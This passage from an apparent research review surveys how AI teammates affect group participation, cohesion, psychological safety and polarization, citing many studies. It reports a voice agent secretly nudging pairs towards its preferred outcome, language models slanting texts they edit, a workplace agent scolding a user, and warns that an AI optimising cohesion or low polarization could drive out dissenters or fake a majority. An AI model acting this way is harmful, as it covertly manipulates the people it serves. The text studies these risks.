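The differences in the survival experiment are small and not significant, but they run in the opposite direction. The GPT-4-based AI was just as tiresome there, repeating itself and writing messages nearly three times as long as the students' despite instructions to be brief. So neither team size nor a wordy AI seems enough to explain the loss in the rescue experiment. A moral dilemma may depend more on people responding to each other than a ranking task does, or the result may not replicate. Adding teams of two students with no AI would help to settle the question.

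Graffius (2026) points out in *A Critical Analysis of "The Social Cost of an AI Teammate"* that the researchers never varied how much the AI talked, so they can't show that its dominance caused the harm. He also notes that the AI teams included only three men. He concludes that the experiment is evidence about one talkative AI rather than AI teammates in general. This conclusion fits the results of both experiments.

 

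Similar patterns have been found outside student chats. In *Perception of an AI Teammate in an Embodied Control Task Affects Team Performance* (2025), teams with an AI communicated less than all-human teams, and the AI communicated more than its human teammates. When the task got harder, the all-human teams talked slightly more and the mixed teams talked less.

### Drawing in quiet members

An AI can also try to correct an imbalance. In *How Should the Agent Communicate to the Group?*, Do, Kong and colleagues (2022) tested ways for a bot to do this. They had 42 groups of three to six strangers spend half an hour writing an advertising slogan for a bake sale. Every six minutes, the bot identified the member who had written the fewest messages or used the fewest different words, and in most conditions it sent a message asking for more. They weighted each message by its relevance, clarity and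 informativeness before calculating the Gini coefficient, so a string of one-word replies counted for little.

| The bot's message | Gini | Embarrassment (1–7) |
|---|---|---|
| General remark about balanced participation (control) | 0.15 | 4.1 |
| Names the quiet member, in public | 0.19 | 3.9 |
| Names the quiet member, in private | 0.11 | 3.4 |
| Addresses everyone, in public | 0.10 | 3.6 |
| Addresses everyone, in private | 0.13 | 3.2 |

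Naming the quiet member in private produced more balanced discussions than naming them in public, where people complained of feeling embarrassed or singled out. Addressing everyone in public worked about as well as the private message. But each condition had only seven groups, and the groups with public naming varied so much that one or two lopsided discussions could account for much of the difference. Every group had a bot, so the experiment can't show whether any of these messages is better than no message.

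Do and colleagues also warn that a group is perfectly balanced if nobody says anything, so they checked total participation, which didn't differ significantly between conditions. In another version, the bot privately asked the most talkative member to bring in the quiet one. Participants found this less intrusive and less embarrassing than naming the quiet member publicly. Another advantage is that the invitation comes from a person.

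An AI that invites quiet people to contribute may not be popular. In *Out of sync*, Nixon, Choi and colleagues (2026) followed 17 student teams over five weeks. Some teams worked with an AI that invited quiet members to contribute, and others with one that challenged hasty agreement. The software limited each AI to roughly 30% of the turns. Students rated the inviting AI less helpful in every session the researchers analysed, and some called it an "annoying cheerleader". Yet the teams that used it rated their own collaboration lower than the other teams did at the start and higher at the end.

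A company choosing between the two by helpfulness would have picked the challenger. It is less clear whether the invitations improved anything. The teams that found their AI least helpful improved the most, and the researchers suggest that students may have bonded over putting up with it. The study had no teams without an AI for comparison, and it mainly measured how students felt about the collaboration, not how evenly they spoke.

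*Amplifying Minority Voices* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to help people who disagree with the majority but would rather not say so. A group member sends an objection privately to an AI, which rewords it and presents it to the group as its own. The paper describes the design but doesn't test its effects on users. The design would make most measures of equity inaccurate, because the member would appear silent in the log and any influence the objection had would be attributed to the AI.

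People also have views about which kinds of help an AI should give. In interviews for *Supporting Allyship in Virtual Collaboration with Artificial Intelligence* (2026), disabled and non-disabled participants considered scenarios in which an AI helped colleagues support each other in online meetings. One participant was happy for an AI to ask for captions but thought people should ask for someone's time directly. Another expected that in a large team everyone would see a request for help and assume that "someone will get to it", so messages to everyone may not work as well in a large meeting as they did in Do and colleagues' small groups.

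### At the table, at its edge or in a side room

An AI's position in a discussion can change how people treat each other, even if its behaviour stays much the same. Johnson, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *I Felt Bad After We Ignored Her*, had 18 pairs of friends, colleagues or partners hold three video discussions with a voice agent called Lisa. In one, Lisa sat at a virtual table with the pair and could speak during pauses. In another, it waited at the edge and could raise a hand, but could not speak until someone invited it. In the third, it was available only in private side rooms, one for each person. Lisa also had a secret preferred outcome and tried to nudge people towards it.

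When Lisa was at the table, the partners tended to look after each other. One participant, noticing that Lisa kept taking their side, worried that their partner would feel crowded out and began to support the partner's ideas. People also felt obliged to let Lisa speak, which gave it more chances to push its preference. Placing Lisa at the edge made less difference than the designers might have hoped, because most pairs soon invited it in out of curiosity and left it there for the rest of the discussion.

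The side rooms made people more competitive. Some used Lisa to collect arguments against their partner, and one asked for an argument that would "destroy their reasoning". People also brought back only what suited them. Lisa's own influence was harder to notice in private, because it combined its preference with praise for whatever the person had just suggested. One pair had agreed on cultural experiences for a school course, went off to consult Lisa, and came back talking about trade.

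A count of turns in the shared room would miss Lisa's influence, because Lisa took no turns there and the humans would get credit for its arguments. It would also miss the influence of a private assistant such as WhatsApp's planned Side Chat. Johnson and colleagues could trace the influence only because they also recorded the side rooms, which would be a serious intrusion outside an experiment. The study had 18 pairs and used an agent designed to persuade, so it is better evidence that this kind of influence can happen than of how often it does.

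### When equal talk is the wrong goal

Equal talk is not always desirable. If Marek has repaired chainsaws for twenty years and the others have never held one, he should probably do most of the talking about chainsaw safety. Joy may have spoken only once because she agreed with everything, or because she was cooking dinner. Variance and the Gini can be the same in these cases as in a group where Ines talks over everyone.

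These measures are still useful for comparing the same group with and without an AI. Marek's expertise and Joy's temperament don't change when the AI joins, so if Joy's share regularly falls from 20% to 5% on similar topics, the AI is a plausible cause. Researchers can make this comparison without deciding what the ideal share would be. They can also use the smallest share to decide whom to question privately. For example, asking Joy whether she had wanted to say something and didn't would show whether she chose to be silent better than any count of her messages.

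Uptake holds up best against the objection if researchers calculate it for each contribution instead of adding it up for each person. Joy can then speak once and still score well if the others take her point seriously. But equal uptake isn't the right goal either, because a sensible group drops bad ideas. Uptake is unfair when two members make equally good suggestions and the group takes up only one. To find such cases, researchers need to judge quality without regard to who was speaking. They could start with the ratings of relevance, clarity and informativeness used by Do and colleagues. The study's three raters agreed closely on a test sample, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.90, but they had to read the messages to rate them.

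## Cohesion and trust between members

Measures of turn-taking and uptake can look healthy in a group whose members dislike each other. Researchers usually have to ask members whether they feel attached to the group, share its aims and would admit a mistake in front of the others. The weaker sense of belonging among the mountain-rescue students suggested that an AI can affect the answers. An AI that argues a lot can make people feel less safe within ten minutes. There is less evidence that an AI can bring a group closer together, and a closer group doesn't always do better work.

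### What the questionnaires ask

*Analysis of Cohesion and Collective Efficacy Profiles* quotes the sport psychologist Albert Carron's definition of cohesion as a group's tendency to "stick together and remain united" in pursuing its goals or meeting its members' emotional needs. The definition covers both task cohesion, which is commitment to the group's work, and social cohesion, which is how much the members like each other. A group may have one without the other. For example, surgeons who don't socialize with each other may still be committed to their work as a team. Some questionnaires cover both kinds, including a 27-item one described in *Automatic Analysis of Collaboration Through Human Conversational Data Resources* (2026).

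Psychological safety is the shared belief that people can take risks in front of the group, such as asking for help or raising an awkward problem. The usual measure is Amy Edmondson's seven-item scale from 1999. Members rate statements such as "It is safe to take a risk on this team" from 1 (very inaccurate) to 7 (very accurate). A group of friends can score high on social cohesion and low on psychological safety if nobody wants to spoil the mood by criticizing a bad plan.

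### From individual answers to a group score

Researchers usually average the members' answers to get a score for the group, but first they check that the members agree. O'Neill (2017), in *An Overview of Interrater Agreement on Likert Scales for Researchers and Practitioners*, explains the most common index:

$$r_{wg} = 1 - \frac{s^2}{(A^2 - 1)/12}$$

*s²* is the variance of the members' answers to one question, calculated here by dividing by one less than the number of members. *A* is the number of possible answers. The denominator is the variance we would expect if people chose answers at random, which is 4 on a 7-point scale. An r_wg of 1 means everyone gave the same answer, and 0 means they agreed no more than they would have by answering at random.

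Suppose two teams of four rate how safe it is to take a risk:

| Team | Answers | Mean | Variance | r_wg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lukewarm | 3, 4, 4, 5 | 4 | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| Divided | 2, 2, 6, 6 | 4 | 5.33 | −0.33 |

If an AI turned the first team into the second, the mean would not change, but two people would feel unsafe. The negative r_wg is a useful warning because it can mean that a group has split into subgroups. O'Neill notes that a common recommendation is to reset negative values to zero, which discards that information.

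Some researchers also drop the teams whose members agree least. *How Knowledge Worker Teams Deal Effectively with Task Uncertainty* did this as the more cautious option, while acknowledging advice against it. In a test of an AI, it would be a serious mistake, because if the AI divides teams, dropping the divided teams removes the evidence.

A high agreement value can also mislead. For a questionnaire with *J* items, researchers often calculate agreement as Jr/(1 + (J − 1)r), where *r* is the average agreement on a single item. If answers vary three-quarters as much as random ones, *r* is only 0.25, but with seven items the formula gives 0.70, a common threshold for averaging members' answers.

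*The Social Blindspot in Human–AI Collaboration* (Yan, Han and colleagues, 2025) reports the spread of 905 people's answers to Edmondson's scale, so we can calculate how closely strangers would agree. Three participants from different groups, with a typical amount of disagreement, would score about 0.85 for agreement. That counts as "strong agreement" in the bands that *The Relationship between Psychological Safety and Management Team Effectiveness* recommends. The three would agree because most people gave fairly high answers. It is therefore worth checking whether members of the same group agree more than members of different groups, and reporting the spread within each group as a separate result.

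### Counting "we" and matching style

People soon tire of filling in a survey after every conversation, so researchers also look for signs of cohesion in the conversation itself. The simplest is how often people say "we". Another is language style matching, which compares how often people use nine kinds of function words, such as pronouns and prepositions. For each kind, the score for two people is 1 minus the difference between their rates divided by the sum of the rates. If prepositions make up 10% of Ines's words and 14% of Marek's, they score 1 − 4/24, or 0.83. The overall match is the average of the nine scores. A third sign is whether members settle on the same names for things.

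*Finding uncommon ground* cites research linking style matching to cohesion in online groups, but that link is not enough to justify using style matching in place of a survey. In the five-week classroom study by Nixon and colleagues, students used more words like "we" in their spoken reflections as the weeks went by, whichever AI their team had. Counting these words would therefore have missed the greater improvement in collaboration ratings with the inviting AI, although those ratings were rough, based on only three questions.

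"We" can refer to only part of a group, as in "We told you on Tuesday." An AI can also make people sound alike without bringing them closer. If Marek and Joy use the same assistant to polish their messages, their writing styles may match because of its edits.

### Robots, chatbots and borrowed words

In an earlier experiment on how machines affect relationships between people, Traeger and colleagues (2020) had 51 groups of three people play a collaborative game with a robot. In some groups the robot made vulnerable remarks after each round, such as admitting a mistake, while in others it made neutral remarks or said nothing. People whose robot made vulnerable remarks talked to each other more, shared the conversation somewhat more evenly and viewed their group more positively.

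Language models have since made it possible to test AIs that follow a conversation. In *Teaming in the AI Era* (2025), an AI called tAIfa gave teams feedback on how they worked together. Members of these teams reported being more willing to work with the same team again than members of teams that received no feedback.

In *Cognitive Spillover in Human-AI Teams*, Riedl, Savage and Zvelebilova (2024) asked whether people carry an AI's influence into conversations with other people. In Study 1, 97 people, mostly students, used ChatGPT to answer five customer complaints. Hidden instructions made the chatbot warm and apologetic for some participants and formal for the rest. Each participant then talked for about five minutes with an interviewer who didn't know which version the participant had used.

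People would probably repeat some of the chatbot's words anyway, because they were discussing the same complaints. So the researchers compared everything participants said with a list of words from their own chatbot and a list from the chatbot of a random participant in the other condition. The average utterance contained 3.00 words from the person's own list and 2.79 from the other (p = 0.0185), a difference of about one word in every five utterances. The paper describes the difference as roughly one extra word in a typical 20-word utterance, which seems too high given these averages.

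The finding is about the words participants used with an interviewer, not with a teammate. Participants had just spent the session writing in the style their chatbot encouraged, so some may only have been describing how they had done the job. Their written answers about how a team should handle complaints did not differ significantly between the two chatbots (p = 0.442), though the researchers say this test had little statistical power.

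### United against a bad assistant?

In Study 2, which used real teams, Riedl and colleagues had 20 teams of three or four (69 people in all) spend 40 minutes on a puzzle about cursed treasure chests. Every five to seven minutes, each team heard a clue from an "AI Puzzle Master". The clues were recorded, so the AI couldn't respond to the team. They were either helpful or unhelpful, and the voice sounded either human or robotic. Five teams heard each combination.

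The teams picked up some of the AI's vocabulary. One team had mentioned the gems seven times and called them "diamonds" each time. After hearing an unhelpful clue that mentioned gems, it said "gem" all eight times before the next clue. Across the puzzle's main terms, use of the AI's word rose by about 6 percentage points after a clue.

The evidence on cohesion is much weaker. Teams with the human-sounding, unhelpful AI rarely said "we", which was the most common pronoun in teams with the human-sounding, helpful AI. The researchers thought the pronouns showed the strongest cohesion in teams with the robotic, unhelpful AI, and suggested that members of these teams united against an obvious outsider. But they report no significance test for the pronoun counts. Each count is a total for all five teams in a condition, so one talkative team could account for much of a difference.

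To measure shared understanding, the researchers asked members six questions about whether their team agreed on strategy and calculated how much their answers varied, so a team whose members all agreed that they had no strategy would get a perfect score. Answers varied most in teams with the human-sounding, unhelpful AI and least in teams with the robotic, unhelpful one. The paper reports F(3, 65) = 5.5, p = 0.041, but that F would give a p-value of about 0.002. The 65 also implies that the test treated each person as a data point, although the measure describes teams and there were only 20.

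Because every team had an AI, the experiment can compare four versions of the Puzzle Master but can't show whether any of them made a team more or less cohesive than it would have been without an AI.

People could plausibly bond over a bad assistant. Nixon and colleagues suggested this as a reason for the improvement in their classroom teams, where finding the AI unhelpful correlated fairly strongly with improving (r = 0.64). But with so few teams, they could not rule out that the correlation only reflected the difference between the two AIs.

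### A contrarian in disguise

Yan and colleagues tested psychological safety with a much larger sample and a proper comparison group. The 905 participants joined three-person text chats in which the other two members were people, AIs or one of each. Nobody had told them AIs might take part. Some AIs encouraged the other members and looked for consensus, while other AIs questioned and disagreed. People identified only 31% of the AIs and mistook 28% of the humans for AIs.

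In the creative task, which was to invent a film plot, psychological safety was 0.67 standard deviations lower in groups of two people and a contrarian AI than in all-human groups, and 0.88 lower in groups of one person and two contrarian AIs. A supportive AI made no significant difference. *Emergent Learner Agency in Implicit Human-AI Collaboration* (2025) reports the same pattern for these two personas.

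The effect seems to depend on the task, though the abstract doesn't make this clear. When groups discussed whom a self-driving car should save, the gap for one contrarian AI was only about 0.07. Perhaps people take criticism of their own film plot more personally. Even in the creative task, the median score with one contrarian AI was 35 out of 49, an average of 5 on the 7-point scale, so most people still leaned towards feeling safe. It is also unclear how much it matters that the contrarian was an AI, because no group included a human who had been told to be difficult.

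The contrarian AI also had benefits. In a survival-ranking task, people who had talked with one improved their own rankings by 0.85 standard deviations more than people in all-human groups. Disagreement may not fully explain this, since people with two supportive AIs also improved more than those in all-human groups, by 0.62 standard deviations.

An AI's behaviour may affect a group more than the knowledge that it is an AI. In *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation* (2026), people played a cooperation game with a teammate labelled human or AI. Their ratings of trust, fairness and cohesion did not differ significantly between the two labels.

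Colleagues who keep working together have more to lose from damaged trust than strangers who chat briefly. For *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'*, Qadri, Denton and colleagues (2026) interviewed 17 people at a large technology company whose teams had an AI agent in their chats. One participant liked that the agent asked two people monopolizing a 1,500-person channel to move to a side thread. But it also mistook healthy debate for conflict and offered to arrange meetings, which colleagues then had to turn down in front of each other. It privately scolded someone for a sarcastic joke. Some people moved sensitive conversations about hiring to places the agent couldn't see, though the interviews can't establish how common this was. If a team does this often, its shared chat may look more harmonious because the difficult conversations happen elsewhere.

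### When a closer group is a worse one

Cohesive groups tend to perform better. In *The Role of Cohesion and Productivity Norms in Performance and Social Effectiveness*, Sidorenkov and Borokhovski (2023) say that reviews published between the mid-1960s and the early 1990s reached conflicting conclusions, but that more than ten later meta-analyses found a positive link of varying strength. In their study of 39 Russian work groups, cohesion was more closely related to members' satisfaction and comfort than to how well they thought the group performed.

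The link between cohesion and performance may exist partly because success brings people together. In a 1994 meta-analysis, Mullen and Copper concluded that performance affects cohesion more than the reverse. They also found that the link came mainly from commitment to the task, not from members liking each other. So an AI that gets colleagues chatting about their weekends may raise social cohesion without helping them do their jobs.

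Cohesion can also strengthen bad habits. If a close-knit crew looks down on hard work, its members may avoid work more effectively than strangers would. In the early 1970s the psychologist Irving Janis popularized the term "groupthink" for cases where a close group's desire for unanimity stops it from considering alternatives properly. His best-known example was the American decision to back the failed Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba. Later research has given his theory mixed support, and many close groups make good decisions.

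Stanley Schachter demonstrated the pressure on dissenters in a 1951 experiment. Student clubs discussed how to treat a young offender, while an actor in each club held out against the majority. Members were more likely to reject this actor than one who agreed with them, especially in the more cohesive clubs.

A model trained only to raise cohesion scores could do so by driving members out. Suppose Marek keeps saying that the tool library can't afford a new saw, and an AI plays down his objections until he leaves. If his cohesion score was the lowest, the average goes up. Evaluators should count the people who leave as well as survey those who stay.

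An increase in cohesion is a better sign if psychological safety hasn't fallen, members agree that things have improved, and people still disagree openly in the chat. For families, friends and volunteers, closeness is also part of the group's purpose. *Longitudinal studies on cohesion in a military context* cites research linking cohesion to greater satisfaction, lower turnover and less stress. A tool library whose volunteers enjoy each other's company, for example, is more likely to have volunteers next year. But groups can also grow closer by turning against outsiders, so two political camps may each become more cohesive while they move further apart.

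## Polarization and sorting into like-minded groups

People may call a group polarized because its members hold widely different opinions, split into two camps, dislike the opposing camp, or talk only to those who agree with them. An AI can change one of these without changing the others, so evaluators need to measure each separately. In one experiment, AI-suggested messages made discussion groups more politically mixed, but hardly anyone changed their mind.

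### Distance, camps and dislike

Suppose six people rate a statement from −3 (strongly disagree) to +3 (strongly agree). Three answer −1 and three answer +1. After a heated discussion, the first three answer −3 and the other three answer +3. The average is 0 both times, but the variance rises from 1 to 9.

Variance shows how far apart opinions are, but not whether they form two camps. For that, researchers can use the bimodality coefficient:

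$$b = \frac{s^2 + 1}{k}$$

Here *s* is skewness, which measures how lopsided the answers are, and *k* is kurtosis, which is high when a few answers lie far from the rest. Skewness is the average cubed difference from the mean, divided by the cube of the standard deviation. Kurtosis is calculated the same way, but with fourth powers. The coefficient is 1 if everyone holds one of two opinions, and 0.56 if answers are spread evenly along a continuous scale.

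The Esteban–Ray index, which two economists proposed in 1994, takes account of how large the camps are and how far apart they stand:

$$P = \sum_i \sum_j p_i^{1+\alpha}\, p_j\, |y_i - y_j|$$

*p_i* is the share of people who hold opinion *y_i*. The setting α, which can go up to about 1.6, controls how much extra weight large camps get. With α at 0, the index is the average gap in opinion between two people picked at random. The table uses an α of 1.

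| Answers of six people | Variance | Bimodality | Esteban–Ray |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1, −1, −1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| −3, −3, −3, 3, 3, 3 | 9 | 1 | 1.50 |
| −3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 5 | 1 | 0.83 |
| −3, 0, 0, 0, 0, 3 | 3 | 0.33 | 0.61 |
| −2, −2, −1, 1, 2, 2 | 3 | 0.82 | 0.54 |

The bimodality coefficient doesn't distinguish mild camps from extreme ones, and it gives a lone dissenter the same score as an even split. The Esteban–Ray index separates these cases, but it treats people at 1 and 2 as belonging to different camps, so the last group, which has nobody in the middle, scores lower than the group with a neutral majority. Merging the answers on each side into one camp, at their average of 1.67, would raise the last group's score to 0.83. Researchers should therefore decide how to group answers before they see the results. For a chat of three or four people, calculating the variance and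 looking at the answers is probably enough.

To measure dislike, researchers often use a feeling thermometer, on which people rate political groups from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Someone who gives their own side 80 and the other side 30 has a gap of 50. If the gap shrinks to 40, they may have warmed to the other side or cooled towards their own, so both ratings are worth reporting. Scientific American describes an experiment in which more than 1,200 volunteers saw altered social media feeds for ten days before the 2024 US election. Moving polarizing posts down the feed made people feel warmer towards the other side, and moving them up made people feel colder. The difference was two to three degrees, which a co-author compares to three years of average change in the United States.

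### Who talks to whom

Sorting is about company, so its measure needs a record of who is connected to whom. Assortativity is the correlation between the opinions of connected people:

$$r = \frac{\sum (x_i - \bar{x})(x_j - \bar{x})}{\sum (x_i - \bar{x})^2}$$

Both sums run over all connections between a person *i* and a person *j*, counting each connection once in each direction, and *x̄* is the average opinion over the same list of connections. For example, if two pairs of people each have one person at −1 and one at +1, assortativity is −1 because everyone's partner holds the opposite view. If the four regroup into two like-minded pairs, assortativity rises to +1, but the variance stays at 1 because no opinion has changed.

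An assortativity of zero is supposed to mean that people mix at random, but in small networks random mixing gives a negative average because nobody can be their own partner. For example, four people, two from each group, can pair up in three ways. Two of those ways pair everyone with someone from the other group, so random pairing averages −0.33. It's safer to look at how assortativity changes than to interpret a single value.

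In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Reduce Opinion-Based Network Segregation*, Huq, Claggett and Shirado (2026) used this measure to test AI that helps people write. Their main experiment had 557 participants from the United States in 60 online sessions, usually of about nine people. Participants first gave their views on seven political topics, and the members of each session then discussed the topic on which their opinions varied most. In each of four rounds, they talked for three minutes in groups of three or four, and then could stay, join another group or start a new one.

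In a third of the sessions, people wrote without help. In the rest, OpenAI's GPT-4o suggested a new message whenever somebody posted, and participants could send, edit or ignore it. Some sessions had writer-fitted suggestions, for which the model received only the writer's opinion and instructions to reinforce it "even if it is divisive". Others had group-aware suggestions, for which the model also received the other members' opinions and had to acknowledge their points and look for common ground. For someone who opposed stricter immigration rules, a writer-fitted suggestion dismissed "fear-driven narratives", while a group-aware one said that children's safety was key but that supporting migrants could enrich the community.

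| | No AI | Fitted to the writer | Group-aware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assortativity, change per round | +0.02 | +0.01 | −0.04 |
| Opinion distance between groups, change per round | +0.11 | +0.29 | +0.05 |
| Opinion distance within groups, change per round | −0.03 | −0.08 | +0.04 |
| All messages, compared with no AI | – | +38% | +20% |
| Messages people wrote themselves, compared with no AI | – | −24% | −24% |

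With group-aware suggestions, assortativity fell by 0.135 over the four rounds, and the trend differed significantly from the one without AI (p = 0.004). With writer-fitted suggestions, the trend did not differ significantly from the one without AI (p = 0.608), so the experiment doesn't show that these suggestions sort people into like-minded groups. But they did make the distance between groups grow faster than it did without AI (p = 0.004). The abstract calls segregation "largely unchanged" with writer-fitted suggestions, which is right for assortativity but leaves out the growing distance.

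The two measures can give different results because assortativity counts connections. A group of six has 15 connections and a pair has only one, so a like-minded pair that splits off barely affects the total.

Only 6.4% of participants changed their stated opinion at any point. The fall in assortativity therefore came almost entirely from people's choice of group, and a survey of opinions before and after would have missed it.

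The writer-fitted condition is a harsh version of personal help, since the model had instructions to be firm and avoid compromise. WhatsApp's writing tool, by contrast, offers to make a message more supportive. The comparison between group-aware suggestions and no AI doesn't have this problem and is the stronger result.

### From tone to choice of group

Huq and colleagues think that friendlier conversation makes disagreement easier to tolerate, so people are more willing to join or stay in mixed groups. They used software to score the tone of messages from −1 to 1. Group-aware suggestions raised the average score by 0.14, and suggestions fitted to the writer raised it by 0.05. In the group-aware sessions, even the messages people wrote themselves became slightly more positive. Without AI, people sounded less positive the further their opinions were from those of their group, and group-aware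 suggestions almost removed this decline. About a third of participants changed groups after each round. The AI affected which groups they ended up in but not how many people moved.

The evidence linking tone to choice of group is mixed. When Huq and colleagues analysed whole sessions, a large number of friendly messages predicted lower assortativity in the next round, and this statistically accounted for the effect of the suggestions. When they analysed individual groups, the coefficients implied that a friendlier tone predicted more diversity in the next round only in groups that exchanged more than about 30 messages, and slightly less diversity in quieter groups. Groups without AI averaged 17 messages at most. The researchers acknowledge that they didn't vary tone experimentally, so the effect of the suggestions is better established than the reason for it.

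Asking people to be constructive didn't have the same effect. In May 2026 the researchers ran 20 more sessions, in which 154 people saw a permanent instruction to acknowledge others' points, find common ground and be cooperative. Tone improved about a quarter as much as it did with group-aware suggestions, and assortativity changed in the same way as in sessions without AI. However, these sessions took place at least eight months after the others and were not part of the same random assignment.

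With either kind of suggestion, people wrote about a quarter fewer messages of their own, and they sent 96% of the AI messages they used without editing them. The groups may therefore have stayed mixed partly because of concessions that the senders would not have made themselves. For example, the opponent of stricter immigration rules might not think that children's safety is relevant to the issue.

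### Which help would the writers choose?

The experiment matters for preference ratings because the design that helps each writer can differ from the one that helps the group. Someone rating a suggested message can tell whether it expresses their view well, but not easily whether it will make another member leave.

Huq and colleagues report only the demographic answers from their questionnaire about participants' experience, so we don't know which suggestions people liked more. The closest substitute is how often people used them. The AI wrote 45% of the messages in the writer-fitted sessions and 37% in the group-aware ones. A developer who treated use as approval would have chosen the writer-fitted design, which did nothing to keep groups mixed.

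Using a suggestion is a crude sign of approving of it, because people may send one to save typing. The researchers also note that the gap could reflect the quality of the suggestions rather than a preference for hearing one's own views. A repeat of the experiment could easily settle this by asking people to rate the suggestions they received.

### Arguing with a chatbot

Most experiments on AI and political opinion involve one person and one chatbot. In *Reducing political polarization through conversations with artificial intelligence*, Hruschka and Appel (2026) had 1,035 US adults chat with a bot that either argued against one of their most polarized views or discussed something unrelated to politics. Arguing with the bot left people with less extreme views. When it also acknowledged their position and asked questions, they felt warmer towards people who disagreed with them than when it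 was merely firm, and were more willing to talk to such people in future.

These results about individuals are encouraging, but the effect on a group depends on who talks to which bot. Suppose the same six people at −1 and +1 each talk to a chatbot that moves them one point towards its own side. If everyone argues with a bot from the opposing side, they all end up at 0 and the variance falls from 1 to 0. If everyone picks a bot from their own side, they end up at −2 and +2, and the variance rises to 4. If everyone uses the same left-leaning bot, they end up at −2 and 0, so the whole group has moved left but the variance is still 1.

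The last case is a realistic worry. University of Washington researchers had Democrats and Republicans make political decisions with help from a standard, liberal or conservative version of ChatGPT. Supporters of both parties leaned towards the bias of the version they used, and Petrova (2025) reports in *Just a few chats with a biased AI can alter your political opinions* that a few exchanges were enough. In one task, participants divided a public budget, discussed it with the chatbot and divided it again. According to GeekWire, Democrats gave more to public safety after talking to the conservative version, while Republicans gave more to education after talking to the liberal one. Republicans did not move significantly further right with a conservative chatbot, possibly because they had little room to. The one-point shift in the example is therefore too simple, and chatbots that share their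 users' views may drive people apart less than it implies.

An AI can also bias a discussion by editing people's messages to each other. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* reports that language models from several popular families slanted texts on contested topics when asked to edit them, for instance in favour of gun control and against atheism. If a whole network uses the same editor, everyone's posts may lean the same way. Measures of the spread of opinions would not detect this shift, so evaluators should also report the average opinion.

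Simulating the group with AI agents would be cheaper than recruiting people, but the agents are biased. NERDS (2026), a research group at the IT University of Copenhagen, summarizes simulations in which agents who all started with the same view on a polarizing topic discussed it. The agents often drifted away from that view, usually in a liberal direction, and standard tests of one model at a time did not detect this bias. A simulated group might therefore appear to depolarize only because of bias in the underlying model.

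Watching a person's next conversation with someone else is a better test of how a private chat affects a group. In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2026), 83 people used a chatbot to prepare for an online discussion. The chatbot opposed their views, reinforced them or stayed balanced. Each person then discussed the same topic with another person. People changed their opinions more with the opposing chatbot but trusted it less, so a developer who selected for trust would have dropped it.

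The reinforcing chatbot also led people to use more agreeable language with their human partner afterwards. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, by contrast, affirming advice made people less willing to apologize. Backing someone's view on a social issue may be less harmful than taking their side in a quarrel. But Song and colleagues had fewer than 30 people per chatbot on average, and agreeable language is weak evidence of a lasting relationship.

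### Saying what the room says

The opinions people state in a chat may not be the ones they hold. *People shift their political opinions to match the room in small group chats* (Dolan, 2026) reports two experiments in which participants chatted with AI agents playing their coworkers. Participants randomly assigned to a conservative-leaning chat expressed more conservative positions than those in a liberal-leaning one, even after the analysis accounted for their own politics. One likely reason is that silence is more noticeable in a small chat than on a public platform, where people can scroll past. Real coworkers might exert more pressure than AI agents, because people have to face them again the next day.

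Lee and Lee (2026), in *Understanding Compliance and Conversion Dynamics in Multi-Agent Collectives*, distinguish compliance (going along with others) from conversion (a real change of belief). The two look the same in a chat log. If the three people at +1 don't share their views because the rest of the chat leans the other way, software that scores the messages will detect less disagreement, even though the variance of the group's private opinions hasn't changed. When people are sorted into like-minded groups, conformity may instead make overall disagreement look larger, because each group sounds more uniform than it is and the groups seem further apart.

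Researchers can reduce the problem by asking for opinions privately before and after the discussion, and again some weeks later. Huq and colleagues calculated assortativity from survey answers, so their result doesn't depend on what people were willing to say in front of each other. Dolan's report also suggests an easy way to manipulate a group. If a few AI agents can shift what people say, someone could add several to a chat and make a minority view look like the majority's.

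### When less polarization is worse

Some disagreements ought to be sharp. In the United States of the 1850s, an AI that moved abolitionists and slaveholders towards the middle would have lowered every index in this section and left millions of people enslaved. Although the indices treat both sides alike, lowering them tends to favor current policy, because the middle of a scale is often close to it. One survey item used by Huq and colleagues was "I want stricter immigration requirements into the U.S." If everyone moved to the midpoint, nobody would press for the rules to change in either direction. That may be a fine outcome, but the people who thought the rules were unjust lose something that those content with them do not.

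Like-minded groups also have legitimate uses. Members of a religious minority may want a place where they don't have to defend their beliefs, and a union planning a strike has good reason to exclude management. Assortativity would count both as segregation. Huq and colleagues accept that lower segregation is not always beneficial, and warn that AI which promotes receptiveness may favour particular norms of civility. For example, the AI may keep offering to soften the wording of someone's serious grievance.

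The case for reducing dislike is stronger than the case for reducing disagreement, because opponents have to share schools and accept election results, and they can do that without agreeing. In the experiment with group-aware suggestions, the groups became more mixed while nearly everyone kept their opinion, which is reassuring.

These measures work better as warnings than as targets. If the thermometer gap widens after an AI joins a community, or people start avoiding those they disagree with, evaluators should find out why. But an AI trained to minimize the variance of opinions could succeed by wearing down the minority, without members understanding each other any better. The ELLIS Institute (2026) describes a mathematical model in which a platform's predictions make its users' opinions more alike. To detect such effects, evaluators need to report which members changed their views and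 in which direction, as well as how far apart the group's opinions ended up.

They also need to know why people left. Huq and colleagues point out that continued contact can expose people to harassment. If a member leaves a group whose majority abuses her and joins people who share her views, assortativity rises, even though leaving was sensible.

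## Toxicity and participation in online communities

Harassment can drive one member out of a group and change how the others talk to each other. People who read hostile comments tend to write more hostile comments themselves, so a rude AI could make a community nastier by influencing what members write as well as through its own posts. Evaluators can check for this by scoring everyone's messages for toxicity, but the scoring software makes some strange mistakes, and toxicity can also fall because people have stopped posting.

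### How software scores toxicity

A toxicity classifier is a program that scores how toxic a message is, usually from 0 to 1. Developers train it on comments that people have labelled as toxic or harmless. The best-known classifier is Perspective API, which Google's Jigsaw unit has offered for free since 2017 and is closing at the end of 2026. Jigsaw defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make people leave a discussion. In *Bye Bye Perspective API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) reviewed 241 papers that use or study the tool. They point out that the instructions for labellers required only one of these two features, so the training labels don't match the definition.

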